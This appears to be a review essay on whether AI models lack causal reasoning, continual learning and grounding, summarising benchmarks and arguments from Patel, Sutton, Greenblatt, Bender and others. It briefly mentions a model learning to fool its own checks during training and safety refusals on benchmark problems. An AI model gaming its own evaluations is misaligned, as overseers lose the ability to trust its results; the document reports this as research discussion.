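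Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all tasks of this kind, an observer could use a perfect agent's decisions to reconstruct the causal network behind the payoff, including which variables influence which and with what probabilities. As with the button and the door in the theorem about world models, the observer finds the point at which the agent's choice flips, this time by varying the mixture of changes to the environment. If the agent falls short of the best payoff by up to δ, the observer recovers an approximate network. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough for an agent to do well after every change.

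Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To judge which patients are at risk without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI would need a similar causal model to make the same move.

The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not alter the environment, so it covers predicting a patient's risk but not treating the patient. (The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues does cover agents whose actions change their surroundings.) The proof also assumes that the agent is robust to changes in every relevant variable, which is far more than most jobs demand. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned some of the causal network but not all of it. They also warn that if the training data leave the causal structure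 undetermined, no training method can produce a fully adaptable agent from those data, which supports the critics.

### Early tests, 2023

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that GPT-4 picked the right direction of causation for 97% of a standard set of paired variables, such as altitude and temperature. Earlier methods had tried to infer the direction from measurements, but GPT-4 saw only the variables' names, so the test mostly measured recall.

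*Causal Parrots*, a paper by Matej Zečević and colleagues from the same year, argues that a model can answer causal questions correctly without representing any mechanism. Because people write down causal facts, the model can learn which statements of those facts tend to occur together. This explains how recall could be mistaken for reasoning, but it cannot explain success on problems whose causal structure is new.

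Two benchmarks from 2023 tried to test formal causal inference. CLadder, by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, asks yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels and supplies the causal graph and probabilities needed to answer them. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reproduces the published scores, in which GPT-4 got 62.0% right and GPT-3.5 got 52.2%, barely better than guessing. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to work through the formal steps, it reached 83.4% on association but only 67.5% on intervention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder cannot show whether a model knows when evidence warrants a causal conclusion, because each question includes everything needed to answer it.

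Corr2Cause, also led by Jin, tests whether models can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of which variables are correlated. The seventeen models the team tried did little better than chance. Further training on the task raised their scores, but the scores fell again when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables.

### Formal inference in 2026

Newer reasoning models, which write out long workings before answering, regularly score over 90% on CLadder. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that this reflects causal reasoning. In many of CLadder's questions about whether a treatment raises the chance of an outcome, comparing the first two probabilities given in the question yields the answer almost every time, whatever the causal graph. A random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees,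 got 87% overall from superficial features of the text. Earlier checks had missed such shortcuts. Jin's team, for example, had replaced ordinary nouns with nonsense words and found that scores hardly changed.

When Clarke and colleagues deleted the causal graph and the background conditions, the scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This result alone is ambiguous, because a competent person without the graph would also compare the two numbers and usually be right. Stronger evidence comes from CounterBench, a newer test with similar questions, on which models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance. Clarke and colleagues think the models' training data probably included copies of CLadder, though nobody outside the companies can check.

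*CausalDS* addresses part of this objection. Its software generates a new causal structure for each problem, has a language model turn it into a story like the one about irrigation, and produces a table of data. The agent then writes code to analyse it. The tasks cover all three levels and test formal inference together with practical data analysis. For some of them, the correct response is that the data are insufficient to answer the question.

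All twelve agents recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, which is largely reading comprehension, since the story describes every link. They differed on what followed from the graph. The most common reasoning error was to claim that the data could settle a question when they could not, usually because the story contained something like a government subsidy for irrigation. The subsidy affects erosion only by influencing who irrigates, so it resembles a natural experiment. But using it to estimate the average effect across all fields requires further assumptions, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every field. Models that got nearly all the answerable questions right declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. Their 95% ranges also contained the truth less than 95% of the time, mostly because a good estimate came with too narrow a range.

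The newest systems were much better at the yes-or-no part. On the harder of two exams, GPT-5.5 answered 64% of 97 such tasks correctly in all three runs, and GPT-6 Astra answered 87%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 81%, although Leban and colleagues had first removed problems that Fable 5.1 refused on safety grounds. On the exam meant to resemble real data sets, Astra averaged 96% on yes-or-no questions, including those it should have declined.

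### Discovery by experiment

Agents do worse when they have to find the causal structure themselves. In *CausaLab*, an agent receives measurements of imaginary crystals governed by randomly generated laws, so it cannot answer from memory. In some tests it can also adjust one crystal's properties and observe the result. It then has to predict the frequency of another crystal. With six variables and only passive measurements, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time but scored 0.47 out of 1 for identifying the causal links. When it could also run experiments, its score for the links rose to 0.80, while its predictions fell to 80% correct. A system can therefore predict well without finding the mechanism, as the taxi and planet networks did. Many agents stopped too soon. Both successful and failed runs left about half the permitted experiments unused, and failed runs ended with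 hypotheses that contradicted their own data. Adding a step in which the agent checked its hypothesis against the evidence raised accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%.

*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents misleading observations. An agent designs drones and sees damage reports only from the ones that return. In one scenario, a working antenna emits signals that attract enemy fire, so most of the survivors have broken antennas. An agent that takes the damage as a sign of weakness will strengthen the antenna and lose more drones. After up to ten test flights using 200 drones in all, the best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, submitted designs with a 68.0% survival rate, against a possible 78–85%. The upper figure assumes perfect knowledge of the hidden equations, so some shortfall is unavoidable. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning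 in their written explanations, which is stronger evidence of a deficit than the survival gap. Agents also often drifted away from good designs they had already found. Larger reasoning budgets did not consistently help, and better scaffolding improved survival but not understanding.

Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, compared language models with the PC algorithm, a decades-old statistical method, to which they added a simple rule for choosing experiments. They scored each proposed causal graph by combining the share of its arrows that were right with the share of true arrows it included. The classical method scored 42.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 31.7% and GPT-5.4 22.9%, about the same as randomly drawn graphs (23.6%). Sonnet scored higher, at 36.1%, when it could not experiment. Deb and colleagues present these results more as a check on their benchmark than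 as a verdict on the models. The test worlds satisfied the assumptions the classical method depends on, and the agents could use only a short list of tools and could not run their own programs. An agent with ordinary access to code could have run the PC algorithm from a free library.

### Kind or degree

The *CausalDS* results show that language models have some causal reasoning, since they can answer questions about interventions on newly invented systems and newer models do better than older ones. Their deficit in formal inference is partial, and it has become small when the task is to read a causal story and calculate an answer. The remaining weakness is mostly in judging evidence. Many models still answer questions that the data can't settle, and even the best understate their uncertainty.

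Whether models lack an ingredient needed for causal discovery is harder to judge. Critics can point out that success came without understanding in both *CausaLab* and *CausalGame*, and that in *CausalGame* neither more reasoning nor better scaffolding produced the understanding, much as one would expect if an ingredient were missing. But GPT-5.2 identified causal links far better once it could experiment, which shows that it can learn from interventions, and a single extra check recovered part of the lost accuracy. The typical failures were stopping early, dropping a good design and not testing a rival explanation. These look more like poor experimental habits than an inability to represent causes, and training might correct them. The leading models in the discovery tests were also older than the ones that did best on *CausalDS*, so the evidence is a better guide to how fast formal inference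 has improved than to how long the deficit in discovery will last.

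## Continual learning

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a system has gone into use. Patel found that models lacked this ability when he tried to get them to help with his podcast. A language model that has spent a week on a firm's accounts starts the next week with the same weights as before. This loss between jobs is similar to what happened in the causal discovery tests, where some agents found a good design and then drifted away from it.

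### Patel's case

In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes a child learning the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends her away at her first mistake, writes detailed notes on what went wrong and hands them to a second student, who must try to play Charlie Parker straight away. When the second student fails, the teacher improves the notes for a third. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Patel thinks users who refine a prompt after each disappointing answer are in the teacher's position.

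Patel doesn't think longer sessions solve the problem, because products such as Claude Code lose some of what the model has learned when they compress a session into a summary. He expects such summaries to work worse outside software engineering. Programming is mostly text, so a text summary can preserve much of it, but an editor's sense of what will hold an audience is hard to write down.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but a developer has to set it up. To train a model for an editor's job by reinforcement learning, the developer would need to build a practice environment for each part of the work. Patel's human editors became very good without such environments, by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. He considers whether a smarter model could use general feedback to invent its own practice problems, but thinks this sounds very hard and isn't sure it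 would work for many kinds of task.

The saxophone analogy suits physical skills better than office work. Its students are beginners, but a model starts each session able to write fluent English, so it can make better use of notes about one client's taste. The teacher can pass on only a written summary, while an agent can receive the complete record of earlier attempts and corrections. Several tests have compared summaries with complete records.

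### Sutton and Byrnes

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, goes further than Patel. In 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the company wants to build AI that keeps learning while it works and runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning", because all learning is continual.

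Sutton and Javed base their case for continual learning on the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so everything an agent knows is an approximation that it must keep correcting. If so, no amount of training before release would be enough. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current methods "weak and inefficient" and says they need fundamentally new ideas. He proposes a system whose parts all learn continually, summarised in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025). Each weight has its own learning rate, which the system adjusts from experience.

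Sutton, who has a company to promote, says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. His estimate is about minds and doesn't measure how much of the economy that quarter could change.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues that nobody can turn an imitation learner into a continual learner. On his account, a model can't learn how to learn by studying records of people learning, because the records show what a person did on Monday and on Friday but not the changes in her brain that made Friday's work possible. A model trained on text from before 1900 might write a good textbook of that period's physics and imitate a puzzled physicist convincingly, but it could not learn by imitation what the physicist would understand ten years later. It would need a learning process of its own to do that, and a model with frozen weights can run one only in its context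 window.

The argument is strong against pure imitation, but developers also train current models by reinforcement learning, which rewards results whether or not a person has ever produced them. Training on text has also given models in-context learning, which is real but temporary learning. The disagreement is therefore about how far in-context learning can go and whether any method could sustain it for months.

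### Why networks forget

A company could in principle keep adjusting a model's weights as work comes in. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so an adjustment that improves one skill can damage another. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network 17 sums that involved adding one, then 17 that involved adding two, and it lost the first set as it learned the second. Ordinary training avoids the problem because developers shuffle the material, so the network keeps returning to every subject. A model that learns on the job gets its material in the order the work arrives, and may never again see work from an earlier client.

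Researchers have several partial remedies for forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) lists methods from 2016 and 2017 that replay old examples alongside new ones, discourage changes to important weights, or add new parts to the network. AI companies use similar workarounds, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. They mix old data with new, or they freeze the original model and train a small set of extra weights on top, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The article also mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

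Networks can also lose the ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues gave a network thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. In a 2023 preprint of the work, accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values, and networks trained this way kept learning.

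Sutton now says that the ideas behind this method make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The 2024 experiments don't establish that, because they measured how well a network learns new tasks. Resetting little-used units preserves the network's capacity to learn, but it doesn't by itself protect what is stored in the heavily used ones. The networks were also far smaller than commercial language models.

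### Why companies freeze the weights

Companies also keep weights frozen for commercial reasons. When every customer uses the same weights, a company can process many requests together on the same chips and test one model before release. If each customer's copy changed every day, the company would have to store and load all the versions, check each one for new faults and keep one client's secrets out of another's answers. LoRA reduces the storage needed because the extra weights are small, but the company would still have to check every version.

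In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, and that an AI could run the training loop itself. Companies hadn't released this as an easy-to-use feature. He guessed they had easier improvements to make elsewhere, and that something other than learning usually held the models back.

Companies do update models quickly when a product makes it worthwhile. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes how the company behind Cursor, a programming tool, retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It does this several times a day, using records of which suggestions people accepted. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. But this works because users make millions of yes-or-no judgements a day and one model learns from all of them.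 The same method wouldn't teach a model what one podcaster likes, because it would have only a few comments a week to learn from.

### Ways to make learning last

The simplest remedy is to keep the whole history in the context window. Nothing is lost and the weights don't change, but the model has to process a growing record that eventually exceeds the window.

Summaries take less space, but they can introduce errors. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), language models wrote lessons from records of past task attempts. When they revised the lessons after each batch of records, they scored 17 to 38 points lower than when they wrote them from all the records at once. This supports Patel's complaint about compaction, since an employee's experience also arrives a little at a time.

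An agent can also keep files of notes and reusable procedures and look up the relevant ones for each job. If it retrieves the wrong ones, its performance can drop as if it had forgotten something, even though the old knowledge is still in the files. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on 12 rounds of code repair. With everything else held fixed, a stored skill could help with its own family of tasks but lower overall performance if the agent also retrieved it for other families. Retrieving skills only for the family they came from reduced the problem.

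Periodic retraining puts the experience into the weights. The *AI 2027* contributor who replied to Patel imagines developers doing an extra fine-tuning run every week at first and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from the model's own work. He calls the first versions "janky" and expects more elegant methods to replace them within months. The approach needs no new theory, but it still has the forgetting problem.

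A model can also write its own training material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues, describes a method called SEAL, in which a model reads a new passage and writes out its implications, and software fine-tunes the model on what it wrote. The researchers test the updated model and reward it for writing material that led to better answers. A small model answering questions without seeing the passage got 33.5% right after training on the passage itself and 47.0% after training on material it had learned to write. However, its answers about earlier passages got worse as the updates accumulated.

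Google researchers have proposed two methods meant to protect a model's older knowledge. Ali Behrouz and colleagues' *Nested Learning* (2025) builds a model from parts that update at different speeds. Fast parts adapt to the current text, while slow parts change rarely and so retain older knowledge. A later method, called sleep, gives the model periods offline. The model first moves what it learned in context into its weights, then generates practice material to rehearse the new knowledge and refine its older abilities.

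SEAL, nested learning and sleep address Patel's objection most directly because they change a model's weights without anyone building a practice environment for each task, but they are the least tested on anything like a job. The evidence for SEAL and nested learning comes from models far smaller than commercial ones, and the large tests of continual learning have mostly measured models with frozen weights that use notes or long histories.

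### Continual Learning Bench

The most informative of those tests on how to measure learning comes from Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, released in June. Their benchmark has six sequences of tasks, each with a hidden pattern that a system can discover only by doing the work:

- Software engineering: fix 19 bugs in two open-source projects.
- Radio monitoring: map which channels are in use from 90 scans, although transmitters go silent for long periods.
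- Epidemiology: estimate survival for 36 groups of patients with a fictional disease, using five studies that each recruit a biased sample.
- Database queries: answer 40 questions about a database with obscure column names, which changes its layout after question 20.
- Poker: play 120 hands against opponents with fixed, exploitable habits.
- Sales forecasting: predict demand at three furniture shops while seeing one shop's figures for one year at a time.

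Each system does every task twice, once carrying its experience forward and once starting fresh each time. The researchers call the difference in average score the gain. To compare tasks with different scales, they divide it by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalised gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

On the database questions, a system scores 1 for a correct answer without exploratory queries, less if it needs queries, and 0 if it is wrong. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged about 0.21 without memory and 0.55 with it. Its gain from memory was therefore 0.35 of a possible 0.79, or 44%. A model that learned nothing would have a gain of zero, however high its score.

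The table gives average normalised gains across the six tasks for the two models that ran with the most kinds of memory.

| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| The company's own coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notepad that the model edits itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories automatically | not tested | 20.2% |
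| ACE, which keeps a playbook and updates it after each task | not tested | 8.6% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems. Their best result, 25.4%, came from a different model than ACE's 8.6%, so the gap doesn't reflect the memory method alone. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full history in context beats ACE by 20.1% to 8.6% and ties with Mem0. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full history captured only 6.2%, the lowest gain of any system. ACE was the most expensive, at $62.8 for a full run against $18.4 for GPT-5.4 with its full history.

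Results varied widely between tasks. Claude Code captured 65.1% of the available gain in sales forecasting, where it could build a data set and a statistical model over several simulated years. On the epidemiology task, almost no system learned anything. In the fifteenth study, one agent decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to a different study and gave all of them the same estimate, although its earlier studies contained relevant evidence. Memory could also hurt performance. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the basic stake) over 120 hands when it played each hand with no memory of earlier hands, but 115 when it kept a notepad.

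The maximum on the database task requires answering every question correctly without looking anything up, which no newcomer could do, so a gain of 25% doesn't mean that models learn a quarter as well as people. Asawa and colleagues give no human scores, though Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, mentions on its *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard that a human baseline is being developed for some tasks. The sequences are also much shorter than months of employment, and none of the systems updated its weights.

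Late in 2026 the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with slightly different averages. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history and Claude Code tied for the highest gain at 24.1%. Mem0 gained 22.4%, compared with 18.9% for GPT-5.4 with its full history, and ACE gained 7.7%. None of the autumn's leading models appears on the leaderboard, so it doesn't show how fast the gap is closing.

### Tests from later in 2026

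Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (June 2026) point out in *AgentCL* that a small gain from memory may only mean that the tasks had little in common. They built sequences in which solutions or evidence from earlier tasks would be useful later, and compared them with ordinary sequences that weren't designed this way. On the ordinary sequences, memory often produced limited gains and sometimes made agents worse. The connected sequences showed more clearly which memory designs helped agents learn. Most jobs involve a good deal of repetition, so the connected sequences are probably the better guide to how agents would learn on the job.

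*SCLATE* (2026) compares complete agents over simulated periods of days to weeks. It covers ten models and three kinds of scaffolding, including Claude Code and Codex, each with its built-in memory or an added system such as Mem0. The models differed widely in how they used the same scaffolding and memory, so a memory design that suits one model may not suit another.

The hardest of the new tests is *Continual Learning Exam*. Professionals wrote its 120 tasks, in fields such as finance and healthcare. Each task has five linked levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. Allowing one revision after detailed feedback raised the completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. However, agents kept their memory with or without the revision, so this gain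 reflects the feedback and second attempt, not memory. An agent that fails the first level also fails the other four, which makes it hard to tell whether it learned poorly or lacked the skill to begin with. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the same ability before the relevant experience, just after it and again after a later update, which would distinguish the two.

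Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested whether experience makes agents better or only faster. Five agents built machine-learning models under a 30-minute limit, either keeping their session and files from one task to the next or starting fresh. After a quarter of the time, agents with experience led by an average of 24.0 points out of 100. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still scored higher with experience than without it. Part of the early lead came from submitting a first working solution sooner, since an agent scored zero until then. Faster work is valuable to an employer, but Patel's editors also got better at the work itself.

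Only one of the new tests, *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), includes people. It has 20 new text games with unfamiliar rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. Players had five or ten attempts at each game and could carry over what they had learned. The top human reached a peak score of 84.3 and the top three humans averaged 79.1, against 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best AI system. But Opus 5.5 had a higher average over all attempts than the top human (61.0 against 53.5) and improved slightly more between early and late attempts (23.0 points against 21.6).

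Learning in these games did depend on memory. When Opus 5 lost all its experience after each attempt, its scores fell slightly over time. The best form of memory varied by model. For the Chinese model Kimi K3, keeping the full history worked at least as well as every method of extracting lessons. For Opus 5, Reflexion, in which the model writes itself short lessons after each attempt, beat the full history on every measure, mostly by small margins. Lessons sometimes hurt performance because the agent drew them too early. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent told itself after a failure to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Ordinary coding software worked best. It let the model save files, run calculations and decide for itself when to look back. With it, Opus 5 reached an average peak score of 74.5, against 66.1 for the best specialised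 method.

The best models learn short games about as well as capable people do. But a few attempts at a text game are weak evidence of how well a model would learn over six months in a job, where feedback is rare and vague and the record of the work won't fit in a context window.

### Sample efficiency and self-checking

Greenblatt accepted that learning on the job matters and shared Patel's doubt that firms could automate most white-collar work without further AI progress. He disagreed that reinforcement learning is a different kind of process from human learning. He guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly, either from a colleague's feedback or from the result itself, and then changing what they do. An AI could learn by reinforcement from the same two kinds of feedback.

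He called the gap a matter of degree because he thought AI was improving on the two weaknesses that hold it back. The first is self-checking. Training rewards a model for getting good judgements, so if it judges its own work unreliably, it will learn to fool its own checks. The second is sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from each experience. A person who loses a client can often work out which email caused it, while a model may need many examples to learn the same lesson.

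Tests suggest that AI is improving at continual learning, with better models learning more from the same experience, as one would expect if the gap is a matter of degree. In *Learn2Play Bench*, OpenAI's small GPT-5 Mini improved by 9.2 points between early and late attempts, while its much stronger GPT-6 Astra improved by 23.8. The logs show that the difference comes from how models use feedback. In a game about choosing food for a king, GPT-5 Mini ignored the feedback and picked dishes by their position on the menu, while Kimi K3 used each rejection to decide which feature of the food to test next.

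Greenblatt also doubted that AI needs to match human sample efficiency. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 calculations in a lifetime and that AI training runs would soon use 10^27, or over 3,000 lifetimes' worth. An AI that learned as much per calculation as the best humans would already be vastly superhuman. Since no such system exists, he expects AI to make up for poor efficiency with volume, by practising in many artificial environments and copying each lesson to every user. On his view, AI could automate AI research before it learns on the job as efficiently as a top human. This challenges the necessity premise for at least one important occupation, but it applies less well to cases like Patel's, where editors learn from one person's taste and cannot practise in bulk.

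Patel moved some way towards a gradual view. In June 2025 he expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI once someone solved continual learning, partly because copies of a model doing different jobs could pool what they learned, though he also expected broken early versions before that. In a December 2025 essay he compared the problem to in-context learning. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that models could learn from examples in a prompt, and developers have been improving this ability since. He expected companies to release something they would call continual learning within a year, but thought human-level learning on the job would take much longer.

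The same essay argues for the persistence premise from AI companies' spending. The companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use spreadsheets and web browsers, which Patel argued would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. The spending is weaker evidence than he suggests, because a company that expected to solve continual learning in three years would still want to sell a model that could use a spreadsheet now.

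If Patel's comparison with in-context learning is right, AI will acquire continual learning gradually. It will be able to do jobs that need only a week's notes long before jobs that take years of apprenticeship. A critic who relies on the premise that the deficit will persist therefore has to say which of these jobs AI must do to be transformative.

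## Grounding in meaning and in the physical world

People who say that AI lacks grounding may be making either of two claims. The semantic claim is that a system that learns words only from other words has no access to what the words stand for. The practical claim is that a system that has never seen or handled anything cannot do jobs that involve objects and places. Someone could accept one and reject the other, and the two claims have very different consequences for the economy.

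### The room, the dictionary and the octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the rules for matching shapes to shapes and hands back answers that a native speaker would accept, yet he understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand language merely by running a program, however good its answers are.

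Ten years later the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a machine could mean something in themselves and not only to the people who read them. He asked whether anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Every definition leads to more unknown symbols, so the learner never reaches the things the words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Harnad's target was narrower than Searle's. He was concerned with meaning, whether or not the machine understands anything, and only with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He also thought the problem could be solved by joining such programs to neural networks.

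Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

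While A only wants to chat, she doesn't notice that the octopus is answering in B's place. She then invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions and asks him to build one and tell her how it works. The octopus cannot build it or work out what would happen, though it might get away with a compliment of the kind B used to send. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus fails at this point because it has no idea what bears and sticks are and has never intercepted a similar message. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends by it, which usually concerns something outside language. On this definition, a learner that receives only the language has nothing from which to work out what the speaker intends.

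### Replies to the octopus

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding:

- Referential: a connection between an internal state and the thing it represents.
- Sensorimotor: a connection between concepts and seeing, touching or moving.
- Relational: the connections of words to one another.
- Communicative: the common ground that speakers establish in conversation.
- Epistemic: a connection between statements and a source of facts.

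Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's problem concerns referential grounding, and that a system can have it without a body or a camera. They draw on theories of representation in which an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and the system has kept the state because the information was useful. Pretraining gives weak support for this, because it rewards a model for matching what people wrote, whether or not it was true. But developers then train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer true answers. They conclude that at least some of these models have the right causal history for their states to be about the world. Images alone don't guarantee grounding, since a model can learn which pictures go with which captions as a statistical pattern.

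A weakness of this reply is that the connection depends on raters, who may not know the facts either. Coelho Mollo and Millière also decline to say whether language models understand anything, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding is worth if it is not evidence of understanding. A similar question arises in forecasting economic change, where it is unclear why a lack of referential grounding would matter.

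In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested how much connection to the world a language model needs. They wrote out small grids as text, each with a mark in one position and a word such as "left", and paired the numerical codes of colours with their names. After a few examples, the largest version of GPT-3 could often name directions and colours that the examples had left out, while smaller models did poorly. To check that the model was not repeating codes memorised from the internet, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole space, which changed every code but kept the relations among them. The model still generalised, but it did much worse when they assigned the codes at random. It had apparently learned from text how colours relate to one another, and used the examples to match those relations to the codes. The grids and codes were also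 text, so the experiment did not give the model any direct perception of colour.

Evidence from much larger systems fits this picture. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) tested whether, when a vision model's internal activity is similar for two photographs, a language model's is also similar for their captions. Agreement rose as the models got larger, and the paper proposed that all such models are converging on one statistical model of reality. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that the shared structure also matches fine distinctions in human judgements.

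Agreement on distances doesn't show that models use the shared structure. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests this by finding, for each word, the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The directions in vision and language models mostly match after a single rotation is applied to one whole set. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to one region of an image inside a vision-language model. This changed which object the model named in that region and nowhere else. The test is persuasive, though the vision-language model had also learned from text, so the two models were not wholly independent.

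The hypothesis also has limits. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but that a vision model and a language model still agree much less than two models of the same kind. They also warn that a network's depth and width can distort the usual measures of similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, trained language models scored 0.612 with one another, while untrained ones with random weights scored 0.864. Some agreement comes from the shared design of the networks, and the trained models still differed in how they reasoned.

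### What would fail if the semantic claim were true

Searle stipulates that the answers from his Chinese room are as good as a native speaker's, so nobody could detect a failure in them. If he is right about machines, they may write contracts and diagnose faults without understanding language, and customers will still pay for the work. His argument bears on whether machines have minds and what we owe them, but it does not limit what they can produce.

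Bender and Koller did predict specific failures. Besides the bear example, they imagined a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and thought it unreasonable to expect the model to run a program correctly. In an appendix, they showed GPT-2 giving useless advice about the bear and failing to complete "three plus five equals". Current models handle both prompts easily. Bender and Koller could reply that the internet, unlike the cable, is full of advice about bears, and that current models haven't learned from text alone. During training, programs check the models' code and mathematics and people rate their answers, and many models also learn from images. Bender and Koller allowed in 2020 that a learner could acquire some meaning if its data included such information.

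That reply protects the argument, but the argument then no longer describes the systems that companies sell, so it doesn't bear on the dispute about the economy. False statements and invented references, which a critic could still cite as symptoms of missing grounding, are failures of epistemic grounding, and developers can reduce them by having a model search for sources and check them. To support a forecast, the critic needs to name work that systems cannot do because they lack contact with the world, and the obvious candidate is physical work.

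### Moravec's paradox and the child's eyes

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could already play draughts and do well on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He explained this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement and very little time to refine abstract reasoning. We find algebra harder than walking because algebra is new and most of the work of walking happens outside our awareness. An AI's skill at office work is therefore weak evidence of how soon robots will be able to clear tables.

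Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the image collection ImageNet, makes the modern case that AI lacks grounding in the physical world in her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025). She calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark". According to Li, even models that take images rarely do better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, or at imagining an object from another angle. She thinks spatial intelligence also underlies discovery, citing Watson and Crick, who found the structure of DNA by building physical models. Her remedy is a world model that generates consistent three-dimensional scenes and predicts how they change with actions. She expects this deficit to end, and she has a financial interest in the remedy because her company, World Labs, sells such models.

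LeCun quantifies language models' shortage of experience by comparing their training text with what a young child sees. A large language model trains on about 3 × 10^13 tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is roughly 10^14 bytes, and a person reading eight hours a day would need about half a million years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds. LeCun assumes that the two optic nerves together carry about 2 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 1.2 × 10^14 bytes through the eyes, about as much data as the model gets from text.

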